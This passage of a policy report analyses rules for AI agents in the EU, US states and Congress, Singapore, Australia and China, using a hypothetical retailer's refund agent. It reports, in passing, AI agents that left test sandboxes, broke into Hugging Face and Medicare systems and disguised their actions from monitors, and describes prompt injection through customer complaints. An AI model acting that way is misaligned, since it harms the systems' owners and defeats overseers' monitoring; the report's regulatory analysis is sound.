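A developer must also put someone in charge of each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A named owner with the duty to decide might have stopped OpenAI's ExploitGym run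 after the June 2026 alert, though appointing one would not by itself have made the danger clearer.

The reporting duties have two weaknesses. The Code gives signatories five days to send a first report after learning of a serious cyber security breach involving their model. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in. A similar attack on a European portal would seem to call for a much faster report, but it would go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's reporting duty doesn't require the developer to warn the victim. The deadline also starts only when the company learns of the breach, so it would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to find it.

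The break-in might not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The definition requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads some program files and leaves a test file on a server may have caused none of these, although the next agent to use the same route could do much more harm.

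Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes and, in the end, have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's publicly known steps have been modest so far. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from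 the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend largely on what the companies themselves declare.

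## What have American lawmakers enacted and proposed?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and the binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. Members of Congress have proposed several bills about agents, while the White House has preferred a voluntary accord. These measures would have little direct effect on an American retailer, because most of the duties fall on the company that trained the model behind the retailer's refund agent.

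### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the larger ones must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

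A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for model providers is at least 3 per cent of annual revenue.

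New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on similar companies. Companies have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident, and SB 53's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The Medicare break-in of June 2026 caused none of these, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it to California. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents did disguise their actions, but lawyers could dispute whether that materially increased catastrophic risk.

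Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary of recent policy by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes a safety audit requirement only to Illinois.

Two more California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors. Crowell & Moring describe the state's new legislation, signed in autumn 2026, as creating a validation process for AI auditors. The process could stop unqualified firms from selling certificates, but it would do less about a qualified auditor who only interviews the manager, unless it also covers how auditors work.

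Colorado's law on automated decisions instead applies according to what a system is used for. It covers systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to lend them money. It probably wouldn't cover the refund agent, but it would probably cover the credit agent described earlier, whatever the size of the model or the company, much as the EU's list of high-risk uses does.

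### Four federal bills on agents

None of the four bills below had become law by early November 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* notes that AI bills have gained little traction in this Congress, so these bills are a better guide to what lawmakers are considering than to what will become law.

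| Bill | Trigger | Duty | Evidence demanded | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Running AI agents, but binding mainly on federal agencies and contractors | Find, identify, monitor and control agents under NIST standards | Machine-readable inventory; tamper-proof logs | Contractors could lose federal work |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing power and at least $500 million in revenue from the system | Keep the ability to shut the system down; obey federal orders | Incident report within 15 days; preserved model and records after an order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaching the rules on emergency orders |
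| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an AI agent | Operators must not be reckless; developers must build reasonable safeguards | None beforehand; courts would examine the safeguards afterwards | Civil and criminal liability; court orders to stop |
| AI AGENT Act | A consumer's agent acting on a large online platform | Platforms must admit registered agents; agents must serve their users | Registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); real-time records | Removal from the register; penalties that can count each user affected |

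### Finding the agents first

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant to a retailer's everyday problems. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in September 2026. They say many organisations do not know which agents are running on their systems. An employee may have switched one on, or it may have come with another company's software. According to the announcement, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), NIST's standards would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, watch for prompt injection and data theft, and revoke an agent's access at any time.

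Suppose the retailer's marketing department buys a newsletter service, and the supplier later adds an agent that reads the customer database. The refund agent's controls would not cover this second agent, because nobody in customer service knows it exists. An up-to-date inventory would reveal it, but would not by itself narrow any agent's access. The refund agent could be listed with the correct label and a verified owner and still be able to open every customer record.

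Axios reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations and that NIST would have a year after enactment to write them. If a new Congress passed the same bill in mid-2027, companies might wait until mid-2028 for the standards, and NIST hopes to have finished its own guidance for agents by then. The bill would then matter most for federal agencies and contractors, which would have to consider the standards when buying and deploying agents. Suppliers that build proper logging into their products for the government might also sell those products to private businesses.

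NIST would also have to decide what "tamper-proof" means. The chained hashes described earlier reveal changes but do not prevent them. A log that nobody can alter is hard to build and hard to reconcile with erasing customers' data. The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sells domain-name services and praised building agent discovery on the domain name system. Both companies would profit from the technical design, though they may well be right about it.

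### A shutdown law for the largest developers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would apply to very few companies. It would cover only those that operate a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offer that technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The retailer does not sell AI, so it would be exempt even if its refund agent ran on the world's most powerful model.

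The bill sets its threshold in dollars and measures computing power at the prevailing market price of cloud computing. If that price halved, a model that would have cost $150 million to develop would cost $75 million and might fall outside the definition, although it would be no less capable. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this then.

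Covered companies would need the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off one or all users, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, from suspending one account to shutting the system down completely. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had followed the order. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means.

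An appeal would not delay the order. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. These are strong powers, but the Secretary could give an emergency order only after deciding that an incident had already happened. Axios's description of authority over models "deemed too dangerous" therefore makes the powers sound broader than they are.

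The definition of an incident covers events of very different severity. One branch requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct. Another covers any case in which a system hides an action from a monitoring mechanism, with no minimum harm. A third covers a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes a system altering operational rules without its operator's permission. Read literally, that might include a shop's refund agent that raised its own €200 limit, and the model's developer could then have to report the change to the department once aware of it.

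However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Both of OpenAI's break-ins and all three of Anthropic's began in internal tests, so a developer could reasonably argue that it did not have to report such an incident or obey an order. A department lawyer could answer that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents attacking Hugging Face's servers had left theirs, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". This is a serious gap in a bill that its sponsors promoted as a response to the attack.

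The gap may exist because the bill's text is stamped 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July and presented the incident as proof that mandatory safeguards are needed. The sponsors could close the gap with one sentence limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

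The effect of the fines depends on the developer's revenue. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at $20 million a day would equal a year's revenue from the technology. A developer that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so the fine would cost it roughly 15 per cent of its revenue for as long as it kept the model running.

If the department ordered the developer to shut down the model behind the retailer's refund agent, 5,000 cases a day would go back to clerks, with only as much warning as the developer could give. The bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, which does not include a shop, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version. The retailer's best protection is a second model it has already tested, or a plan to cover the work of 31 extra clerks.

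### Making someone answerable for hacking

American law already gives victims some ways to hold a company responsible for what its AI agent does. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, says the law usually treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company cannot blame the software as it might blame a disobedient employee. A Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for a wrong answer from its chatbot.

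Hacking laws are harder to apply to companies whose AI agents break into computers, because these laws require intent or knowledge. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. But OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright sees the same difficulty with similar state laws, since a company that did not know what its agent was doing could hardly have acted knowingly.

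The AI Agent Accountability Act would lower the standard of fault. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the operator or developer.

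The bill's tests can be compared with four standards of fault. A company acts intentionally if it meant to do the thing, recklessly if it knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, and negligently if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. The bill's test for operators is a form of recklessness. Its test for developers seems closer to negligence, which is a low bar for a crime, so a court might read it narrowly.

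In the Hugging Face case, a prosecutor would have little trouble proving knowledge, because OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability at the time. The dispute would be over whether a sandbox with a known history of leaks was a reasonable safeguard. The bill's phrase "had reason to know" reduces the incentive to avoid testing a model in order to know less about it, because a developer could not easily claim ignorance of something every competitor tests for.

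The bill would do almost nothing about the refund agent. An agent that pays a false claim or sends a stranger's address to a fraudster misuses access that the retailer gave it, which is not hacking in the ordinary sense. Victims would still have to rely on the general law of negligence, contract and data protection.

Some plaintiffs have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case and points out that it published a report on the incident, slowed development and held back a model. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the court, among other things, to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Although the lawsuit concerns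 past conduct, such an order would be very close to a licensing rule.

### The customer's agent at the shop door

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act concerns agents that work for consumers. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its central provision is a right of delegation, which would let a person appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings on a large online platform. The platform would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the person.

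Warner aims partly to promote competition. His office's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act*, argues that consumers need real choices and that an agent with access to someone's e-mail and credit cards must act as a fiduciary, legally bound to put that person's interests first. An agent could not use customer data for advertising profiles or act against its user's instructions. Its provider would register with the FTC, and independent bodies could certify it. CyberScoop adds that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

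The draft bill described in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) would let a platform limit or charge for excessive traffic, such as an agent that checks one price thousands of times an hour. The platform could also refuse an agent on security grounds, but would have to report its reasons publicly, give the provider a proposed 14 days to fix the problem, and accept an appeal to the FTC. Agents would have to keep real-time records for their users and could not pass their authority to another agent without specific consent.

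Most of these provisions would help a large marketplace that receives refund claims from customers' agents. Registered agents would connect through a separate channel instead of using the customer's password, so the platform could check each agent's identity and permissions and block one agent without locking the customer's account. The bill does not address agents that operate the customer's browser, and a shop would still struggle to tell those agents from the customer.

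Davis Wright Tremaine point to a larger omission, which is that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who pays when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose a customer's agent misreads a returns policy, sends back the wrong kettle and accepts a €20 store credit in full settlement. The customer, the shop and the agent's provider could each say that one of the others should bear the loss. Warner's draft would have had the FTC develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes, which recognises the issue but defers the answer.

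Certification would create a presumption that the provider complies with its duties, though an opponent could rebut it with evidence. If certifiers check only documents, the presumption would protect providers whose agents have never been seriously tested for prompt injection. Requiring platforms to admit outside agents also creates a security risk, because each such platform gives attackers another interface to probe.

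### Audits in the federal proposals

None of these four bills would require regular outside audits of frontier developers, but a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would. According to Cybersecurity Dive, their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish risk frameworks and reports, and hire an "independent verification organization" to audit their compliance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify these organisations.

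The pair then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. Certification by a public body would help address the lack of agreed standards for auditors, but it would not remove the conflict of interest if developers choose and pay their auditors. An audit of compliance with transparency duties can show that a company described its controls accurately without showing that they are strong enough.

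Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also require secure testing before deployment and provide for voluntary incident reports. Tests before release would not have covered the research model used in the Hugging Face attack. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended mandatory embedded evaluations during development and internal use, which would cover such models.

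### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The one-page accord has no legal force. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The first layer includes preventing models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.

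The outside-auditor clause commits each signatory to work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a real commitment to outside scrutiny, but the standard is the company's own intention. If a monitoring tool is meant to raise an alert and does so, it works as intended, even if the staff on call then let the agents carry on, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

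The clause leaves other matters to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Its wording also doesn't specify how often audits must happen, what the auditor may see or whether anyone must publish the result. METR's arrangement with Anthropic would satisfy the clause, but so might a consultant who spends a week reviewing documents and reports only to the board.

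The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. For now, it continues the government's practice of asking companies for voluntary commitments. President Biden obtained similar promises in 2023, and Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

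### Pay afterwards, prove it beforehand, or promise

Hawley argues that AI agents are products, and that companies that make dangerous products should pay for the damage. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he predicts that developers would take more care in training their models if they knew they would be liable. One practical advantage of this approach is that lawmakers don't have to know in advance which safeguards work, because the companies have that knowledge and a reason to use it. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin had already proposed treating AI systems as products in the AI LEAD Act of 2025. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

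Liability deters only if victims find out they were harmed. Suppose the refund agent leaks the details of 1,000 customers a year and causes each of them €50 of harm, or €50,000 in total. The retailer could prevent this for €10,000. If one customer in 20 learns of the leak and successfully claims, the retailer pays €2,500, which is less than prevention would cost. Prevention would save it money only if more than one in five successfully claimed. The incidents of 2026 suggest that larger victims can also fail to notice harm, because Hugging Face was the only one known to have detected its intruder without help.

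A supporter of liability can reply that the law need not depend on individual victims. Attorneys general can sue on behalf of many people, courts can award more than the proven loss, and victims would learn from mandatory incident reports that they have a claim. These are good answers, but the last one implies that liability works better with at least one duty imposed beforehand. They also do not help when the damage exceeds the company's assets, since a bankrupt developer pays for only part of the damage and knows that in advance.

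There is also disagreement about how strict the rule should be. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state injury law and the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. But he warned that criminal laws written for people may require an intent that is hard to prove, and he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, a victim would not have to show what a careful laboratory would have done, which is nearly impossible. A developer would also have to pay for a retailer's mistake in giving an agent 400,000 records, unless the law divided the responsibility between them.

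Developers are already using contracts to shift liability to the businesses that use their AI. The law firm Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's updated terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide whether the developer or the retailer bears the loss, but it does not normally stop a shopper whose address leaked from suing the developer, because she never signed it. If Congress made developers liable and left these contracts alone, a developer might pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the retailer.

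Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that Hawley's earlier bills on liability and testing would set back American AI and the economy. Fear of lawsuits could keep useful agents off the market, especially those from small firms that cannot afford a long case. But under the AI LEAD Act, part of a developer's liability depends on failing to take reasonable care, so a careful firm would have a defence on that ground, though proving it in court could be expensive.

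Supporters of duties that apply before harm occurs point to harms that money cannot repair. Compensation cannot make a leaked medical file private again, and a lawsuit might reveal that a hospital's agent lacked an off-switch only after the harm was done. Democrats at the hearing focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, and Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said voluntary commitments would not be enough. Hawley partly agrees, since his bill with Blumenthal would require tests before release.

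Republicans on the subcommittee mostly responded by citing competition with China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst argued that the United States must stay competitive and keep innovating, which is also the administration's position. If a country makes its developers wait and a rival doesn't, it could lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how others build these systems. This is a strong argument against holding back each model until a federal department has finished testing it, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report a break-in within 72 hours or keep a working shutdown procedure, because neither takes long enough to determine which country leads. The thresholds also spare small companies. A second risk is that written duties go out of date while companies keep complying with them, as the bill drafted three days before the Hugging Face disclosure shows. Revising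 the definitions every year would help, if the agency has people who understand the models.

The administration's case for voluntary standards rests on more than China. Six competitors signed the accord while the bills in Congress awaited a vote, and it did not need definitions of "agent", "incident" or "frontier" that would hold up in court. Some signatories have done more than its terms call for, as Anthropic has with METR's embedded team.

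According to Krishnan, Blumenthal answered that companies that call themselves "morally bound" can choose to stop being so. The accord's public promise could still have some legal weight, because the FTC can pursue deception and a company that announced audits it never commissioned might have deceived its customers. But enforcing a promise this vague would be slow and uncertain, and would depend on an agency whose chairman helps lead the administration's new task force on AI. Hawley opposes giving companies an antitrust exemption and a role in writing their own regulations, since they would have an interest in setting standards that they already meet and new competitors do not.

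Even if all six signatories keep their word, the accord commits no other company. Crowell & Moring note that it purports to represent companies "deploying" frontier models, a much larger group than those training them, and that nobody knows whether deployers will adopt it. A retailer that builds a refund agent on a signatory's model has promised nothing about its own access limits, logs or audits. The retailer could also buy a model from a developer that hasn't signed.

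## What does guidance written for AI agents ask of companies?

Singapore has written guidance for companies that, like the retailer, build or buy an agent and use it. IMDA published its framework for agents in January 2026 and a longer version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, with no penalties for ignoring it, and most of its recommendations are steps that organisations "should consider". Companies can use it now, unlike the practical guide that NIST is planning, but IMDA expects to keep revising the framework.

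### Judging the risk beforehand

The first of the framework's four parts covers limiting risk before an agent goes live. A company starts by asking whether the task suits an agent, since an ordinary program with fixed steps may do it better. It then looks at factors that make harm more severe or more likely. The table applies IMDA's factors to the refund agent as it was before the retailer added any controls.

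| Factor | The refund agent | What the retailer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Pays out money, where mistakes matter | Lower the limit for each refund |
| Sensitive data | Can open 400,000 records | One record per case, and no memory between cases |
| Outside systems | Reads strangers' messages, sends e-mail, instructs a payment company | Reply only to the address on file |
| Scope of actions | Reads and changes records | Let it write only the outcome of the case |
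| Reversibility | Cannot recall e-mails, and recovers money only in part | Hold refunds for a few hours |
| Autonomy | Chooses its own steps | Fix the order of steps for common cases |
| Complexity of the task | Interprets complaints under a returns policy | Send unusual cases to a clerk |
| Outside supplier | Runs on a rented model | Require notice of changes to the model |
| Complexity of the system | Works alone, but other agents may read what it writes | Review each new connection |

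Many of these changes repeat controls the retailer has already adopted, but the one for autonomy is new. IMDA measures autonomy mainly by how far an agent decides its own steps, but also by how closely people are involved. The retailer could write a procedure in which software looks up the order, checks the date and confirms that nobody has refunded it, and the model only judges whether the complaint describes a fault. The agent would then have far fewer chances to do something unexpected, although it would still handle 5,000 cases a day without approval and a clerk would see no more of its work. The retailer would not need any more staff.

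For the last row, IMDA recommends taint tracing, or mapping every route that untrusted data can take through a system. The map might show that the refund agent copies a sentence from each complaint into the customer's record, where a marketing agent reads it a week later. A hostile instruction in a complaint could then reach the marketing agent, even though that agent never deals with customers.

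The framework does not weight the factors or set a limit for their total. Two retailers could therefore both follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same agent. One could improve eight factors, leave all 400,000 records open and decide that the remaining risk was tolerable, while the other could refuse to use the agent.

### Making people answerable

Under the second part, the company that deploys an agent stays accountable for it, even if somebody else built it. IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior managers decide what the agent may be used for and what data it may reach, and product teams build and monitor it. Security staff set baseline protections and test the agent by attacking it, while the employees who use it follow the rules and report faults. At the retailer, a named director would have to approve the agent's access to customer records, a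 decision that might otherwise fall to whichever programmer connected the database.

The advice on approvals is harder to apply. IMDA says checkpoints for human approval can include irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments. If the retailer required approval for every e-mail, a person would again have to review nearly every case. Approving only the payments would take about six clerks, if one case in five ends in a refund. But the framework also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, so the retailer could defend its €200 threshold.

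IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how quickly they respond, to check that approval has not become automatic. A low rejection rate can mean either that reviewers are careless or that the agent makes few mistakes. If ten of the 100 cases that clerks see each day are bad, a clerk who makes no errors rejects 10 per cent. If the agent improves until only one is bad, the same clerk rejects 1 per cent. The planted claims suggested earlier avoid this ambiguity.

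IMDA also advises blocking an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. For example, a 3 a.m. request to pay a refund to a new card would wait until morning.

### Technical controls and informed users

In the third part, IMDA prefers limits built into the system to limits written in the agent's instructions. A test it ran with Google and two other Singaporean agencies supports this preference. An agent that helped people apply for social assistance was supposed to leave out personal details the application did not need, but it included them in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated everything it had been given as required. IMDA suggests that more specific instructions could help. For the refund agent, it would be safer never to give it details it does not need.

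Companies should test an agent's whole sequence of steps, not just its final answer, and repeat the tests because the agent may respond differently to the same input. They should also test agents together. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue. Each agent might pass its own tests, but customers would still be promised refunds that the second agent blocks. After testing, companies should release the agent gradually and review significant changes, such as a new model, before they take effect.

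The fourth part concerns users. The retailer should tell customers at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person they can complain to. This goes further than the notice the EU's AI Act requires for the refund agent. The retailer need not publish its exact limits, because doing so would mostly help fraudsters.

Employees who work with agents also need training, including practice in the tasks the agents have taken over. IMDA warns that they may otherwise forget how to do the work themselves. If the retailer had to shut down the refund agent for a week, it would need people who could still settle complaints.

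### Two companies' accounts

The May version includes case studies, which appear to be largely the companies' own accounts. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle internal requests for IT help. Before launch, it scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the lowest-risk requests, about 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer. For the next 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

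The retailer's existing rules fit this scheme, with refunds to the original card in the lowest tier, refunds to a new card in the middle tier and changes to the agent's own limits in the highest. If refunds divided as Dayos's requests do, clerks would handle 2,000 cases a day, which would take 100 hours in total, or a day's work for 12 or 13 people. The saving would be much smaller than the retailer hoped for, but refund cases are probably more uniform than Dayos's requests.

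Dayos's lowest tier also shows how easily a company can misjudge reversibility. It includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos counts as fully reversible. The company can withdraw an impostor's access, but it cannot retrieve files the impostor has already copied. The requester confirms the agent's proposal, so this step does not stop an impostor, and the reviewer audits only a sample afterwards. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate.

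Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that other software cannot read. The agent sees only reference codes, and the environment blocks any action outside the credential.

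A retailer could copy the main idea without special hardware. The refund agent does not need a customer's card number or address. It can request "€40 to the original card for order 48,213", and the payment system can fill in the rest. The case study claims that this design eliminates the risk of leaks from the agent's context. That claim is too strong for refunds, because customers often put personal details in the complaints the agent reads. Terminal 3 also sells this kind of technology.

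### The cyber security agencies' advice

The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate also consists of recommendations, but they are stricter. The agencies advise companies to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. They also suggest looking for ways to avoid using an agent, including by eliminating low-value work. The retailer could, for instance, refund customers automatically whenever the courier records a parcel as lost, so that no model would read a message in which someone could plant an instruction.

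Some of the agencies' advice is more specific than Singapore's. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged action. A person should review any request to delete logs. In the agencies' example, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies also recommend regular outside reviews of systems with privileged access, whereas IMDA recommends regular audits but does not say that outsiders should do them.

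The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but they evidently expect some organisations to go further, because their guidance also covers riskier actions. It recommends that several agents approve actions of moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those of high stakes. Approval by several agents adds little if they all run on the same model and read the same hostile complaint, since whatever misleads the first may well mislead the others. For refunds, the ordinary code that already checks each payment is cheaper and more reliable.

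### China's policy

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities issued implementation opinions on the safety and promotion of AI agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the document covers technical foundations, security, applications and the wider industry, and names 19 uses to encourage. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a separate subject of governance.

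In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official links agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions to leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also cites an August 2025 government target for adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027.

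Implementation opinions are a policy document, not a statute, so binding requirements are more likely to come from technical standards and existing law. According to a machine translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the authorities support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, and encourage companies in other fields to follow the relevant standards. They also want tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's non-compliant behaviour. A shop's refund agent is outside the named fields, though the list is not exhaustive.

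### Common ground, and what companies do with it

All three governments' texts connect risk to what an agent is permitted to do and recommend starting small. IMDA suggests releasing an agent first to trained users or in lower-risk systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. The Chinese opinions call for starting with easy uses before moving to difficult ones. The retailer could begin with refunds of up to €20 on one product line, where a mistake costs little and a clerk can read every case.

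Guidance differs on how much risk is worth taking to use agents. The cyber security agencies are the most cautious, Singapore's IMDA leaves the decision to each company, and China has a national target for adoption. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's top-down approach, which lists priority uses, with Singapore's bottom-up one. Neither IMDA's framework nor the agencies' guidance sets figures for a spending cap, the number of tests or how long to keep logs, so a retailer has to work these out for itself.

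There is little evidence on whether companies follow such advice. The Singaporean case studies cover organisations that chose to take part, so they cannot show what other companies do. Even these organisations do not all follow the central recommendations. IMDA advises giving each agent only the access it needs, but Stability Solutions, one of the companies it features, designed its internal system of 26 agents to have as much information as possible so they can coordinate work across the company.

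Stability Solutions is much more careful with an agent that talks to outsiders. That agent gets only selected data, and employees read outsiders' messages before it does. The company expects to drop this vetting as the agent becomes safer, which may be optimistic if prompt injection never has a complete fix. The same precaution would not work for the refund agent, because someone would have to read all 5,000 complaints.

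Contracts could make parts of the guidance legally binding. IMDA advises companies to settle security and data protection duties in their agreements with suppliers, and suppliers could also set terms for their customers. If the retailer's payment company made a daily refund cap a condition of service, the retailer would have to keep to it, although no government requires one.

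## Which older rules on data and money already apply?

Older laws already require some of the limits that voluntary guidance recommends. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any use of customers' personal data, whether by a clerk, a conventional program or a language model. Financial regulators have required automatic limits on trading software for more than a decade.

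### Data protection when the agent chooses its own steps

Under the GDPR, the retailer is a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It may use only the data it needs for a specific purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. Its systems must apply this rule by default to how much data they collect, how long they keep it and how accessible it is. If the refund agent needs at most 5,000 records a day, the retailer would struggle to justify letting it open 400,000, even if the agent never opened the rest. The AI Act sets no such limit for this agent.

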